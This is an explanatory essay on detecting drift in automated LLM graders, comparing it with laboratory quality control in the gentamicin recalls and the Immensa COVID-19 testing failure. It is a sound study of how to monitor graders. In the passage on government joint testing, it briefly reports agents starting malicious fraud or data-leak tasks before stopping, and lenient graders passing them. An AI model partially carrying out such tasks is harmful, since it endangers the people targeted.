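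When the gap between two graders' scores changes, the team cannot tell which grader changed without a third grader or a set of control items. The gap can also change because the graders treat a new kind of response differently. If both graders depend on the same model and the provider updates it, the gap may stay the same even if both graders have drifted.

### Joint tests by government institutes

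Government AI institutes have compared graders with people on shared responses, though they were not studying drift. Their network, formed in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). A NIST document describes a pilot in October and November 2024 in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on three standard benchmarks to learn how to run a test together. The pilot did not compare graders.

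*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger exercise in ten languages. Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's safeguards. One automated grader scored the responses, and the participating institutes had people label the same ones. Vij, Chua and colleagues consider the grader promising as a first check but still want human review, especially for responses with subtle harms or mixed signals. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again, so the human standard also shifted.

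Japan and Australia also reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests in slightly different computing environments. Those reruns generated new responses, so any difference in the results could come from the tested model, the computing environment or the grader.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested AI agents. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Singapore led, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two automated graders and human annotators then judged the same records of the agents' actions. The larger grader's pass-or-fail verdict differed from the human one on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller grader's on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The smaller grader's developer claims support only for English.

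Many disagreements came from how the graders interpreted the task or the rules. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, people failed it for partial compliance, while some graders passed it because the harm was incomplete. The graders were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. An early grading prompt listed only ways to fail, and some successful outcomes were flagged as failures until the team added definitions of a pass.

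These figures do not isolate the effect of any one grader setting. France tried another grading prompt, but only as a proof of concept on a different model. Korea varied the temperature of an agent, not of the graders. People also disagreed with each other about borderline tasks, so a grader that disagrees with a person is not always wrong.

The cybersecurity part of the exercise compared whole test procedures. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office varied temperature, prompts, tools and token limits for two agents on tasks with a definite solution. The choice of benchmark affected success most, and a higher temperature worsened one agent's performance. The results don't show how a grader's scores vary on a fixed response.

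### Separating a strict grader from a hard item

In an exchange of this kind, each grader may score only some of the responses. A low average could then mean a strict grader or poor responses. Educational testing has long had this problem with human examiners, and uses statistical rater models to separate the two. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply one called the many-facet Rasch model to human ratings of AI output. It says

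log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

Quality is a property of the response, difficulty of the criterion, and severity of the rater. A rater's thresholds show how readily that rater moves from one score to the next, and a rater who avoids extreme scores has an unusual pattern of thresholds.

Suppose a response of quality 1.5 is graded pass or fail on a criterion of difficulty 0.5, with a threshold of 0. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 has an 82% chance of passing it (log odds of 1.5), while a strict rater with a severity of 1 has a 50% chance (log odds of 0).

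The model can separate severity from quality only if raters overlap. The scores below are invented.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader P | 8 | 6 | Not scored |
| Grader Q | Not scored | 4 | 6 |

Responses 1 and 3 appear to be about equally good, even though P gave response 1 an 8 and Q gave response 3 a 6. Both graders scored response 2, and Q's score was two points lower, so P would give response 3 about an 8 too. Without response 2, nobody could tell whether Q was stricter or had received a worse response. One shared response is too noisy, so a real design needs many.

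Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI systems. Agreement between raters, measured with a kappa that gives more weight to large differences, was only 0.31 for coherence and 0.50 for factual accuracy. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After correction for rater effects, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the summaries written by people. Severe raters who favoured the middle of the scale had scored one of those two models.

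That new ranking is tentative, and the researchers call the work a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately for each source and could not estimate a single model covering all of them. Separate fits do not automatically share a zero point, so comparisons between sources are less reliable than comparisons between raters within one source.

The same model could treat an automated grader as one more rater and estimate its severity each month. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that human raters' severity also drifts and needs monitoring. However, severity depends on the whole grading setup. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), changing the scoring protocol moved four graders' average scores by 22 to 46 points out of 100, so a severity estimate from one protocol would not apply under the other.

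A single severity figure would also hide a change like Gemma's, which made the grader stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. If every grader overrates long answers, the model will attribute the high scores to quality because it includes no other explanation for them. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data that statisticians designed this family of models for.

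### What a proficiency scheme for graders would need

Teams should take part in a recurring scheme with their complete grading setups, because two teams can use the same model with different prompts and parsers. The organiser should be independent of the companies that sell the models. A government institute could organise it, since several have already written annotation guides and recruited people who speak the necessary languages.

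The organiser would have to keep items secret before each round. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* explains that testing organisations publish their frameworks but not their live questions. Once a participant has sent an item to a commercial API, the organiser can no longer control who keeps a copy, so it should use most items only once. To check whether a new set is harder than the last, the organiser could score every round with a few open-weight graders, run on its own machines with fixed weights and software.

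Assigned values should not come from the graders' own consensus. In Kohli's main dataset, all nine graders were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so another grader that got those items right would have looked faulty when compared with the consensus. Some items can have values that do not depend on opinion, such as whether code passes a test. For the rest, the organiser could ask five people to label each item and accept a label when at least four agree. Items without that agreement are still useful for detecting change, but the organiser should report them separately and leave them out of any pass mark.

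Five samples per round, as in laboratories, would be far too few. A round needs about 180 bad responses to measure a sensitivity of about 0.80 with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With a similar number of good responses and some contested ones, the total might be 400. Five labels on each would take 2,000 human judgements a round, or 24,000 a year for monthly rounds. If 50 teams shared the work, each would make 480 judgements a year.

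Monthly rounds would detect a lasting fault about two weeks after it began, on average, plus the time needed for scoring. Extra rounds after major model releases would help, since many participants would be changing graders at the same time.

### The case against a scheme

The standard for a good answer varies between products, whereas glucose is the same substance in every laboratory. A grader that does well on the organiser's items may therefore do badly on a retailer's recommendations. In the audit, no grader performed best on all four datasets. Teams would also be tempted to tune their prompts to the scheme's rubric, or to send its items to a better grader than the one they use every day.

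The number of participants could also be misleading. Fifty teams might use only four or five underlying models. As with laboratory peer groups, comparing teams that use the same model would not reveal a weakness they share. Frozen control items, meanwhile, cost a team very little to run and can detect a change within a day.

The case for having several graders score the same responses is strongest where organisations publish scores under a common rubric and readers compare them. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to keep the same rubrics and graders when they compare models, and to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Separate organisations often cannot share a grader, but scoring a common set of responses would show how much their graders differ. A team that scores only its own product would usually learn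 more by spending the same money on human labels for the product's recent responses.

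## Two gentamicin recalls that peer comparison missed

Gentamicin is an antibiotic whose effective dose is close to a harmful one. Too much can damage the kidneys, usually temporarily, or hearing, sometimes permanently. Hospitals therefore measure the drug in patients' blood and adjust the next dose. In Australia, Roche's gentamicin test read 15–20% too high until a recall in May 2016. The test returned that September and read 20% too low until a second recall in March 2017. Koerbin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay*, reviewed the records of one laboratory that missed both faults.

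| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 25, 2016 | Roche warns that patients' results are too high and recalls the reagent |
| June 1, 2016 | The laboratory switches to a test made by Thermo Fisher |
| September 12, 2016 | Roche offers its test again, with an instruction to multiply every result by 0.8 |
| October 20, 2016 | The laboratory starts using the revised Roche test |
| March 20, 2017 | The Australian regulator announces a second recall because the factor of 0.8 is wrong |
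| March 24, 2017 | The laboratory decides to return to the Thermo Fisher test |

A patient with a true level of 1.2 milligrams per litre would have had a result of about 1.4 during the first fault and 0.96 during the second, which is below the laboratory's cut-off of 1.0. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists republishes the regulator's notices. *Recall of ONLINE TDM Gentamicin assay and Preciest TDM I Calibrator* lists the danger of the first fault as too little gentamicin in the blood, which could let an infection spread. *Recall of ONLINE TDM Gentamicin* lists the danger of the second as an overdose. Doctors later reviewed 12 months of selected patients and had reported no harm when Koerbin and colleagues published.

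The original error had probably gone by the time laboratories applied the correction factor of 0.8. Multiplying results that were 15–20% too high by 0.8 would have left them only 4–8% too low. The second error was a full 20% shortfall, which is what the factor would produce if the results were already correct. The second notice told laboratories to set the factor back to 1.

### What the controls showed

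The laboratory measured two controls, with targets of 6.76 (SD 0.21) and 1.56 (SD 0.06). Both stayed within their limits, as the controls in Nanjing did. If they had risen by 15%, as the patients' results did, they would have been 4.8 and 3.9 SD above target, and the chart would have shown the fault at once. One lot of control material named in the recall notice did not show the effect either.

One earlier hint came from internal quality control (IQC). Koerbin and colleagues mention "10 IQC rule violations" that occurred before the first recall. This could mean ten separate violations, but they go on to call it "this rule", so they may mean the 10-x rule, which is violated when ten results in a row fall on one side of the mean. The laboratory treated these violations as warnings, and they went away on further testing.

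The second fault did show on the chart, where controls fell below the lower limit several times after October 2016. Staff had carried the limits over from the Thermo Fisher test and were still deciding whether to widen them for the Roche test, so they only kept watch.

The laboratory also routinely reset the controls' targets when a method changed, and Koerbin and colleagues blame this for the missed second fault. Roche had also reassigned the values of its own controls when it introduced the factor. Suppose a control used to read 1.56. Multiplied by 0.8, it reads 1.25, and if the laboratory makes 1.25 the new target, the chart can no longer show that 0.8 was the wrong factor.

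Resetting a target is normal practice. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* advises laboratories to do it when the mean shifts by more than 1 SD, because the old target would cause false alarms. They should first look for the cause and check their results against a peer group or a proficiency scheme, but the peer group check works only if the peer group's own results are sound.

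### A peer group that shared the fault

The laboratory took part in the Royal College of Pathologists of Australasia's proficiency scheme, which compared each participant with the median of those using the same method. The other Roche laboratories had the same faulty reagents, and later the same faulty factor. Suppose a sample contains 2.0, the laboratory reports 1.58, and its peers' median is 1.60. The laboratory passes because its result is within about 1% of the median, even though it is 21% below the true value.

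In the scheme's data, the Roche group's results were also well apart from those of laboratories using other methods. Staff probably blamed the processed sample material, a reasonable first guess because such "matrix effects" are common. But a matrix effect should stay roughly constant as long as the material and the methods do. A gap that opens or changes direction needs another explanation, and Koerbin and colleagues want laboratories to investigate every such change. They add that few organisers provide simple tools for spotting one.

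An organiser can also test directly whether processing caused the gap. *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data* recommends including unprocessed human serum in an occasional round of external quality assessment (EQA), another name for proficiency testing. If the gap remains in the unprocessed serum, processing did not cause it.

### Averaging patients' results

Patients' own samples avoid the matrix problem because they are the samples the test is designed to measure. In 1965 Hoffmann and Waid proposed the "average of normals", which averages the patient results that fall within the normal range. According to Westgard QC's *Six Sigma*, the method assumes that large groups of patients have nearly the same mean, so a change in the mean suggests a problem with the instrument.

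The modern version is a moving average. The laboratory chooses a block size, say 100, and each new result replaces the oldest one in the block. If individual results have a mean of 1.0 and an SD of 0.8, the average of 100 has an SD of 0.8 / √100 = 0.08, and the 3 SD limits are 0.76 and 1.24. A single patient result of 30 would raise the average by 0.29 and set off a false alarm, so laboratories discard or cap extreme values.

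A larger block has narrower limits but reacts more slowly. If the test suddenly reads 20% high, the average of 100 is only 10% high after 50 more patients. Some laboratories use an exponentially weighted average instead:

new average = λ × latest result + (1 − λ) × previous average

With λ at 0.065, half of a sudden shift appears in the average after about ten results. The average is noisy, though, varying about as much as a plain average of 30 results.

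Another option is to count the results in the block that are above a cut-off. Counts work well at low concentrations, where a small shift moves many patients across a cut-off that matters to doctors. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Application and insights on patient-based real-time quality control*, describe a hospital in Beijing that detected a problem with a batch of reagent from the daily share of positive results for a thyroid antibody.

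Laboratories that analyse blood cells have used patient averages for decades, but Paxton reports that conventional controls still dominate elsewhere, despite an international working group's recommendation in 2019. Westgard (2020), in *Trying your patience while trying out Patient-Based QC*, says the idea is "re-discovered" every 15 years and that this is roughly the fourth attempt. He objects that it has too many settings to tune, and that a whole block has to pass before anyone knows whether the instrument is working. Van Rossum, Bietenbeck and Cervinski, in *Benefits, limitations and controversies on patient-based real-time quality control*, are more optimistic, though van Rossum owns a company that sells software for it. They agree with Westgard that conventional controls remain essential.

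### The gentamicin records, replayed

Koerbin and colleagues tried both methods on old gentamicin results from the main laboratory and from laboratory W in the same network. They took the first half of 2015 as the stable period, used blocks of 100 results, and set limits at 3 SD. For the average, they removed the 4.4% of results above 5.0 mg/L. The cut-off for the count is 1.0 in the text but 5.0 in a figure legend. The legend is probably an error, because with a cut-off of 5.0 the count would average about four per block and vary far more than the published limits allow.

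| | Main laboratory, average | Main laboratory, count | Laboratory W, average | Laboratory W, count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fault: alarm | March 20, 2016 | March 13, 2016 | November 13, 2015 | January 9, 2016 |
| Second fault: alarm | None | None | None | March 15, 2017 |
| Distance from centre line to limit | 40% | 50% | 15% | 21% |

At the main laboratory, both alarms for the first fault came more than two months before the recall. Only one of the four charts detected the second fault, five days before the regulator announced it.

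The last row of the table explains most of the failures. The level of gentamicin in blood depends on the dose and on when the nurse draws the sample, so it varies far more between patients than the level of something the body regulates tightly, such as sodium. If results are independent, the main laboratory's limit of 40% on an average of 100 results implies that individual results had an SD of about 133% of the mean. At laboratory W it was about 50%. A 20% drop moved the main laboratory's average by only 1.5 times the SD of that average, so each separate block of 100 had about a 7% chance of crossing the limit. Raising that chance to 84% would take a block of about 700 results, which would delay detection of a fault.

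Laboratory W's average missed a 20% drop even though its limit was 15%, so wide limits do not explain the miss. Removing extreme values may be part of the reason, because a drop can bring high results below the cut-off and back into the average. Suppose results above 5.0 are removed, and the remaining 96 of 100 have a mean of 1.0. After the drop, the mean of those 96 is 0.8, but two results that used to be just above 5.0 now read about 4.5 and are no longer removed. They raise the average to 0.88, so it falls by only 12%.

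The alarms for the first fault are weaker evidence than their dates suggest. A rise of 15–20% would have moved the main laboratory's average at most halfway to its limit, so chance or a run of patients with high levels must also have contributed to the March alarm. Koerbin and colleagues don't report how often the charts gave false alarms or when the faulty lots reached each laboratory, so the November 2015 alarm at laboratory W could be a very early detection or a false alarm.

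### When the patients change

A patient average can also move because the patients have changed. In CAP TODAY, the pathologist George Cembrowski writes that samples from a kidney unit can shift a hospital's average creatinine, and that samples tested at night and at weekends come from sicker people. He expects that as analysers become more precise, hospitals that investigate an unusual average will find a change in patients more often than a fault. Monitoring patient averages suits large laboratories that test mostly healthy people. One in Pennsylvania replaced some of its control measurements with averages of 60 patients' results and saved $33,000 in a year on materials and labour.

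The mix of patients can change with the time of day. Jiang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Time-of-Day-Associated Variation in Serum CO2 Patient-Result Distribution*, analysed 168,957 carbon dioxide results from a Beijing hospital. Patients already on the wards supplied 76% of samples at quieter times but 29% between 10:00 and 13:00, when outpatients and emergency patients arrived. The mean result rose from 23.0 to 23.6 millimoles per litre. With one set of limits for the whole day, the false alarm rate was 0.062% at quieter times and 0.955% at the peak. Separate limits for the peak cut its false alarm rate to 0.069%, but detecting a 12% error during those hours then took 236 samples instead of 109. The researchers chose the peak hours using the same data they tested on, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

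The same hospital tried restricting the average to similar patients. In *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) grouped 144 departments by the mean and SD of their creatinine results and kept the 124 with low means, which excluded the kidney and intensive care departments, among others. They then compared the averages from two analysers receiving almost the same stream of patients. The table shows how often a sample triggered an alarm when one analyser read 5.28 micromoles per litre too high, about 7% of a typical result.

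| Method | Alarm rate during the fault | Alarm rate without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| All departments | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Similar departments only | 15.6% | 5.0% |
| Similar departments, two analysers compared | 28.8% | 11.6% |

The ordinary average was almost useless for detecting a fault this small, since it gave nearly as many alarms when there was no fault. Comparing two analysers detected the fault sooner but doubled the false alarms. The gain from choosing similar departments is uncertain, because the alarm rate during the fault was only 5.3% with another reasonable set of limits.

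All the analysers in Beijing used the same lots of reagent. A bad lot would have shifted both averages together and left the comparison unchanged, just as the gentamicin fault left the Roche laboratories in agreement.

Another way to avoid the problem is to compare each patient's result with their own earlier results. Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, track the share of patients whose result has changed by more than normal biological variation would explain. An influx of kidney patients would not raise that share if their previous results were just as high.

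### Average scores on live traffic

A dashboard that tracks a grader's average score on live responses works like a hospital laboratory's moving average of patient results. Its one advantage over the hospital version is volume. Suppose scores on a 10-point scale have a mean of 7 and an SD of 2. With blocks of 100 responses, the alarm limits are 0.6 points either side of the mean, and a grader that becomes 0.3 points harsher will usually go unnoticed. With blocks of 1,000, the limits narrow to 0.19 points, and the same change triggers an alarm about 96% of the time. A product with 4,000 responses a day fills a block of 1,000 in six hours.

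Larger blocks don't correct for changes in the mix of traffic. Suppose coding answers score 6 on average, casual conversation scores 8, and each makes up half the traffic. If coding falls to 30% at the weekend, the overall average rises from 7 to 7.4. That rise is within the limits for a block of 100 but far outside those for a block of 1,000. As larger blocks reduce the noise, changes in user traffic cause a larger share of the alarms. Cembrowski expects the same pattern in hospitals.

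The team can remove this effect by averaging each kind of request separately and combining the averages with fixed weights. If coding and conversation always count equally, the weekend figure is 7.0 again. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* applies a similar principle to weekly human checks at Netflix. Netflix samples the same categories every week so that the weeks are comparable, and examines newly added titles separately.

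Fixed weights help only while the requests within each category stay similar. If users start asking harder coding questions, the average coding score falls even though the grader hasn't changed. The team could look for narrower groups that change less, such as automated requests that repeat the same task every day. These groups resemble Beijing's low-creatinine departments and have the same drawback, because the team would miss a fault that affects only the excluded traffic.

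The harder problem is that developers change the graded system on purpose. A hospital can treat a lasting shift in the test results of a stable group of patients as a sign of trouble, but a shift in live scores may be what the developers wanted. Netflix's team treats a sustained fall in the share of explanations that pass at the first attempt as a sign that the generator has become worse, but a stricter grader would also lower that share.

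An A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product over the same period, can separate some of these causes. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends running graders on data from such tests to learn whether the version the graders prefer also does better with users. A team could also watch for drift this way by leaving a small share of users on the old version for a few weeks. Combined with control items, whose scores change only if the grader changes, this gives a different pattern for each cause.

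| What changed | Scores of the new version | Scores of the old version | Control items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graded system | Shift | Steady | Steady |
| The users' requests | Shift | Shift | Steady |
| The grader | Shift | Shift | Shift |

The patterns are less clear when two things change at once, or when the grader changes only how it treats a style of answer that the old version never produces. The old version must also run on a pinned model, or it may change too.

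When the live average triggers an alarm, a grader team could sensibly adapt a hospital routine that Westgard describes. Hospital staff run the ordinary controls, remeasure four patients' samples on another analyser, and check which patients came in recently. The grader team could rescore its control items, have a different model grade a few dozen of the same responses, and read a sample of recent requests.

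### Resetting the baseline after a grader update

After replacing a grader, a team usually has to reset the dashboard's baseline, because the old one would produce constant false alarms. The gentamicin laboratory reset its targets for the same reason. The reset can hide a real decline in the system, especially if the team releases a new version in the same week.

In this invented example, every new grader is a little more lenient than the last, and the system gets worse at about the same rate.

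| | Pass rate the original grader would give | Leniency added since the start | Pass rate on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 0 points | 80% |
| First update | 76% | 3 points | 79% |
| Second update | 73% | 5 points | 78% |
| Third update | 69% | 9 points | 78% |

The figure on the dashboard never falls by more than a point at a time, and the team accepts each new figure as the baseline. By the third update, the system has lost 11 points. Something similar happened in Norway, where average blood glucose readings rose over more than seven years in both healthy people and people with diabetes. *Calibration* attributes the rise to changes between reagent lots that the manufacturer had not corrected, rather than to a decline in people's health.

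To avoid this, the team has to measure each shift in the grader by scoring the same saved responses with the old and new versions, and keep a running total. In the example, subtracting the accumulated 9 points from 78% gives the true 69%. tianpan.co's *The Eval Pickle* (2026), a post on a software blog, suggests running both graders on live traffic for one to two weeks. The same blog's *The LLM Judge Is a Versioned Dependency, Not Neutral Infrastructure* (2026) recommends logging the date, both versions and the measured shift for every change of grader, and marking the change with a vertical line on the dashboard. If the team cannot measure the shift, perhaps because the provider has already withdrawn the old version, it should start a new chart.

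Teams are more likely to investigate a fall in scores than a rise. tianpan.co's *LLM-as-Judge Drift* (2026) describes how a grader update can raise scores in the same week as a prompt change, and the team takes the rise as proof that its change worked. Users complain two months later. The post advises rechecking the grader after any such coincidence, whether scores rise or fall.

A reset also needs a check from outside the group that might share the fault. The gentamicin laboratory needed other methods or fresh serum for this, and a model grader needs people to check its scores.

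Each week, Netflix compares its grader with the people who label the sample, so it doesn't rely on an old baseline. At least three raters review each explanation, and the majority view counts as correct. The grader must score no lower than the raters' average minus two standard deviations of their scores. If three raters match the majority on 95%, 92% and 86% of items, the minimum is about 82%. If they match on 92%, 91% and 90%, the minimum is 89%. The wider band is meant to allow for weeks when the items are hard, but careless raters would also widen it, and a grader that had become worse could then pass.

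## A COVID-19 laboratory that reported too few positives

The gentamicin laboratory was not tracking an average of patients' results when its test went wrong. Staff in England's COVID-19 testing programme did receive a similar figure every day, the share of each laboratory's tests that were positive, but they did not use it to look for errors. In autumn 2021, one laboratory issued about 39,000 false negatives before anyone stopped it.

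The laboratory, in Wolverhampton, belonged to a private company called Immensa Health Clinic. It ran PCR tests for NHS Test and Trace, a government service that became part of the new UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) on October 1, 2021. A PCR test copies the virus's genetic material in repeated cycles until a machine can detect it. Laboratory staff set a threshold for how much virus counts as a positive result, and Immensa's staff set it wrongly.

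According to UKHSA's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*, published in November 2022, the laboratory ran 417,000 tests between September 2 and October 12, 2021. It reported about 9,000 positives, where UKHSA would have expected 52,000. UKHSA later lowered its estimate of the shortfall from 43,000 to 39,000. The investigators were UKHSA staff who had not worked on the testing programme. They examined how the government had managed the laboratory, not how Immensa made the mistake.

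### Checks on the laboratory

Immensa's last check before launch, reported on August 26, 2021, compared the PerkinElmer test it would use with another test of its own and with results from a laboratory in Milton Keynes. The PerkinElmer test found every positive and gave no false positives. UKHSA could not tell whether this comparison was too weak to expose the wrong threshold or whether staff set that threshold afterwards. Samples containing plenty of virus would have tested positive even with a threshold that missed weaker ones.

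The contract required accreditation by UKAS, the national accreditation body, but Test and Trace accepted a promise to apply instead of enforcing this. UKAS accredits a particular test at a particular site. Immensa had applied for accreditation of its private work, but in August 2021 it dropped the PerkinElmer test from the application, so the assessment then in progress covered a different test from the one that failed.

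Once testing began, Test and Trace relied on Immensa to run its own control samples and report any problems. The investigators found no record that Immensa reported any, and no evidence that Test and Trace looked at the control results. The original contract had five performance indicators, such as turnaround time and capacity, and none measured accuracy.

In February 2021, during an earlier contract, Welsh officials noticed that the laboratory was reporting unusually many positives among care home staff without symptoms. Test and Trace asked Immensa about it and pasted the company's answer into its reply to the Welsh officials. Welsh microbiologists sent a more detailed report in April, and the investigators found no response to it. The autumn error went in the opposite direction, but the Welsh team had found the earlier anomaly by comparing positive rates, which nobody did in September.

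### A positive rate below 1%

On most days in September and early October, the Wolverhampton laboratory reported fewer than 1% of tests as positive. *Epidemiological impact of a large number of incorrect negative SARS-CoV-2 test results* (Hounsome, Herr and colleagues, 2022) gives an average of 2.44% for its English samples over the whole period, against 11.26% for the rest of the network. A few brief spikes raised the laboratory's average above its usual daily figure. In one, the rate rose from 0.4% on September 22 to 17.4% on September 24, reached 18.9% on September 26, and was back at 0.4% on September 28. The investigators did not look for the cause.

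The team that circulated these figures concentrated on turnaround times and unreadable tests. It told the investigators that positive rates varied too much with the mix of samples, since people with symptoms test positive more often than people having routine checks at work. This problem affects any average of patients' results, but it could not explain a gap this large. When Hounsome and colleagues adjusted for age, region, date and type of test site, their estimate of false negatives rose from 33,000 to 39,000.

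A simple alarm for days when the laboratory's positive rate fell below half the network's would have been enough, because it would have gone off on most days. Tighter limits would have been less practical. With about 8,800 English samples a day and a true rate of 11.26%, chance gives the daily rate a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points, so limits based on chance alone would trigger an alarm at every change in the mix of samples.

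A chart of regional infections could also have revealed the fault. *Early detection of variants of concern via funnel plots* applied control limits to each region's reproduction number, the average number of people that one infected person infects. The South West, which sent many samples to Wolverhampton, fell below the lower limit by September 9 and stayed there for about two weeks. This kind of chart can stop showing a fault that persists, because the reproduction number reflects growth in reported cases. It falls when a laboratory starts to miss cases, but returns to normal if the laboratory keeps missing the same share.

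### Five weeks of conflicting results

The first signs of the problem came from people who had taken both a rapid home test, which detects the virus's proteins, and a PCR test. Anyone who tested positive on the rapid test had to confirm the result by PCR.

| Date in 2021 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| September 8 | At a Bristol school, 60 of 62 people with positive rapid tests had negative PCR results | A regional team logged it locally |
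| September 22 | A test site in Weston-super-Mare reported fewer positives since its samples began going to Immensa | No record of an investigation |
| September 23 | A South West team asked for a review of three possible causes: swabbing, rapid tests and PCR | The next day, officials advised people to trust the PCR result |
| September 30 | Two people with negative results from Immensa had positive PCR results from another laboratory | Unclear |
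| October 7 | Epidemiologists showed that the conflicting results were concentrated in certain regions, especially the South West | UKHSA began to compare laboratories |
| October 12 | Staff identified Immensa's exceptionally low positive rate | UKHSA suspended testing there |

Several teams investigated the complaints at the same time, under separate chains of command. The incident centre that led the work handled about 8,000 issues a month. The team overseeing the laboratories did not join its discussions until about October 7. Public health advisers thought the rapid tests were probably at fault. An internal review later blamed the delay on a belief that "it could not possibly be the laboratories or PCR tests".

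It was reasonable to suspect the rapid tests. Bird (2022), in *Study‐design in pandemics*, recalls that when English secondary schools reopened in March 2021, statisticians correctly predicted that PCR would contradict half of the pupils' positive rapid tests. Few pupils were infected, so false positives made up a large share of the positives. By September infection was much more common, so a false positive should have been a less likely explanation when a negative PCR followed a positive rapid test.

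In Bird's weekly figures for England, 8.3% of positive home tests that could be matched to a PCR result had a negative one in the last week of August. The share reached 17.7% in the week to October 6 and fell back to 8.1% in the week after the suspension. The first weekly rise, to 9.7%, was already about six times what sampling error would typically produce, though Bird warns that other factors also affected these figures.

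The national figure understated the local problem. Bird calculates that if regions with 10% of the confirmatory tests caused a national rise from 8% to 12%, the share in those regions must have risen to nearly 50%.

### Extra infections and deaths

People with a false negative could go back to work or school and infect others. Hounsome and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing the worst-affected areas with similar areas that had sent few samples to Wolverhampton. They used rapid test results, which the fault had affected less than PCR results. The programme had assigned samples to laboratories based on spare capacity rather than local infection rates, so the comparison was close to a natural experiment.

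| Effect in the worst-affected areas | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reported cases | 24,100 | 5,700 to 34,100 |
| Extra infections | 55,000 | Not given |
| Extra hospital admissions | 680 | −574 to 1,830 |
| Extra deaths | Just over 20 | −25 to 154 |

The ranges for admissions and deaths include zero, so the data alone do not establish an effect on either. Hounsome and colleagues still think extra admissions are likely, because 55,000 infections would lead to between 550 and 1,100 admissions at the hospitalisation rates of the time.

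Suspending the laboratory on September 22, when the test site in Weston-super-Mare raised its concern, would have prevented about half of the 39,000 false negatives, assuming they were spread evenly over the period.

### Monitoring after the incident

A separate UKHSA document (2022) describes the changes that followed. Staff now compile a report on positive rates across all types of test to spot unexplained differences, and they check a regional report on laboratory performance every day. The teams that oversee laboratories and investigate incidents work more closely together, and investigators record the reasons for their decisions. UKHSA also began requiring new laboratories to be accredited before they could start COVID-19 testing. It has not published the alarm limits for the new reports, so it is unclear how large a difference would prompt an investigation.

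### Estimating sensitivity from the positive rate

A laboratory's positive rate depends on prevalence, the share of tested people who are infected, and on the test's sensitivity and specificity:

reported rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the true positives and the second the false positives. Immensa reported 9,000 positives in 417,000 tests, or 2.2%, but UKHSA first expected 12.5%. If false positives were negligible, the sensitivity was 2.2 / 12.5, or about 17%. With a specificity of 99.5%, some of the reported positives would be false and the sensitivity would be only about 14%. Both sensitivities are relative to other PCR laboratories, which also miss some infections.

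Sensitivity on an ordinary day was well below the average. On a day with a positive rate of 0.5% and the same expected rate, it would have been about 4%.

UKHSA could not have learned any of this from the reported rate alone, because a perfect test would also give a rate of 2.2% if 2.2% of the people tested were infected. To estimate the sensitivity, UKHSA needed a prevalence figure from outside the laboratory.

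### Correcting the flag rate of a grader

The formula also works in reverse. If a team knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the prevalence:

prevalence = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula. The same correction doubled a false improvement in the earlier example of coding agents.

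If a safety classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 125 of 1,000 responses, the estimated share of bad responses is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 10%.

The team has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

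where p is the flag rate, n the number of live responses, θ the corrected rate, s the sensitivity, c the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of labelled bad and good responses. With 100 of each, the 95% interval in this example runs from about 4% to 16%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because 90% of live responses are good and a small error in the false positive rate affects all of them. Lee and colleagues' method for dividing the labels would use about 156 good responses and 44 bad ones, which narrows the interval slightly.

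Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, and it reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they examined. But none of the seven graders they assessed was accurate enough to justify the extra step statistically, because averaging the same number of human labels directly would have given a less variable estimate.

### When sensitivity has drifted

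Lee and colleagues show in simulations that the correction remains valid if bad responses become more or less common. This is its main advantage over several alternatives. However, the correction assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity have not changed since the team measured them.

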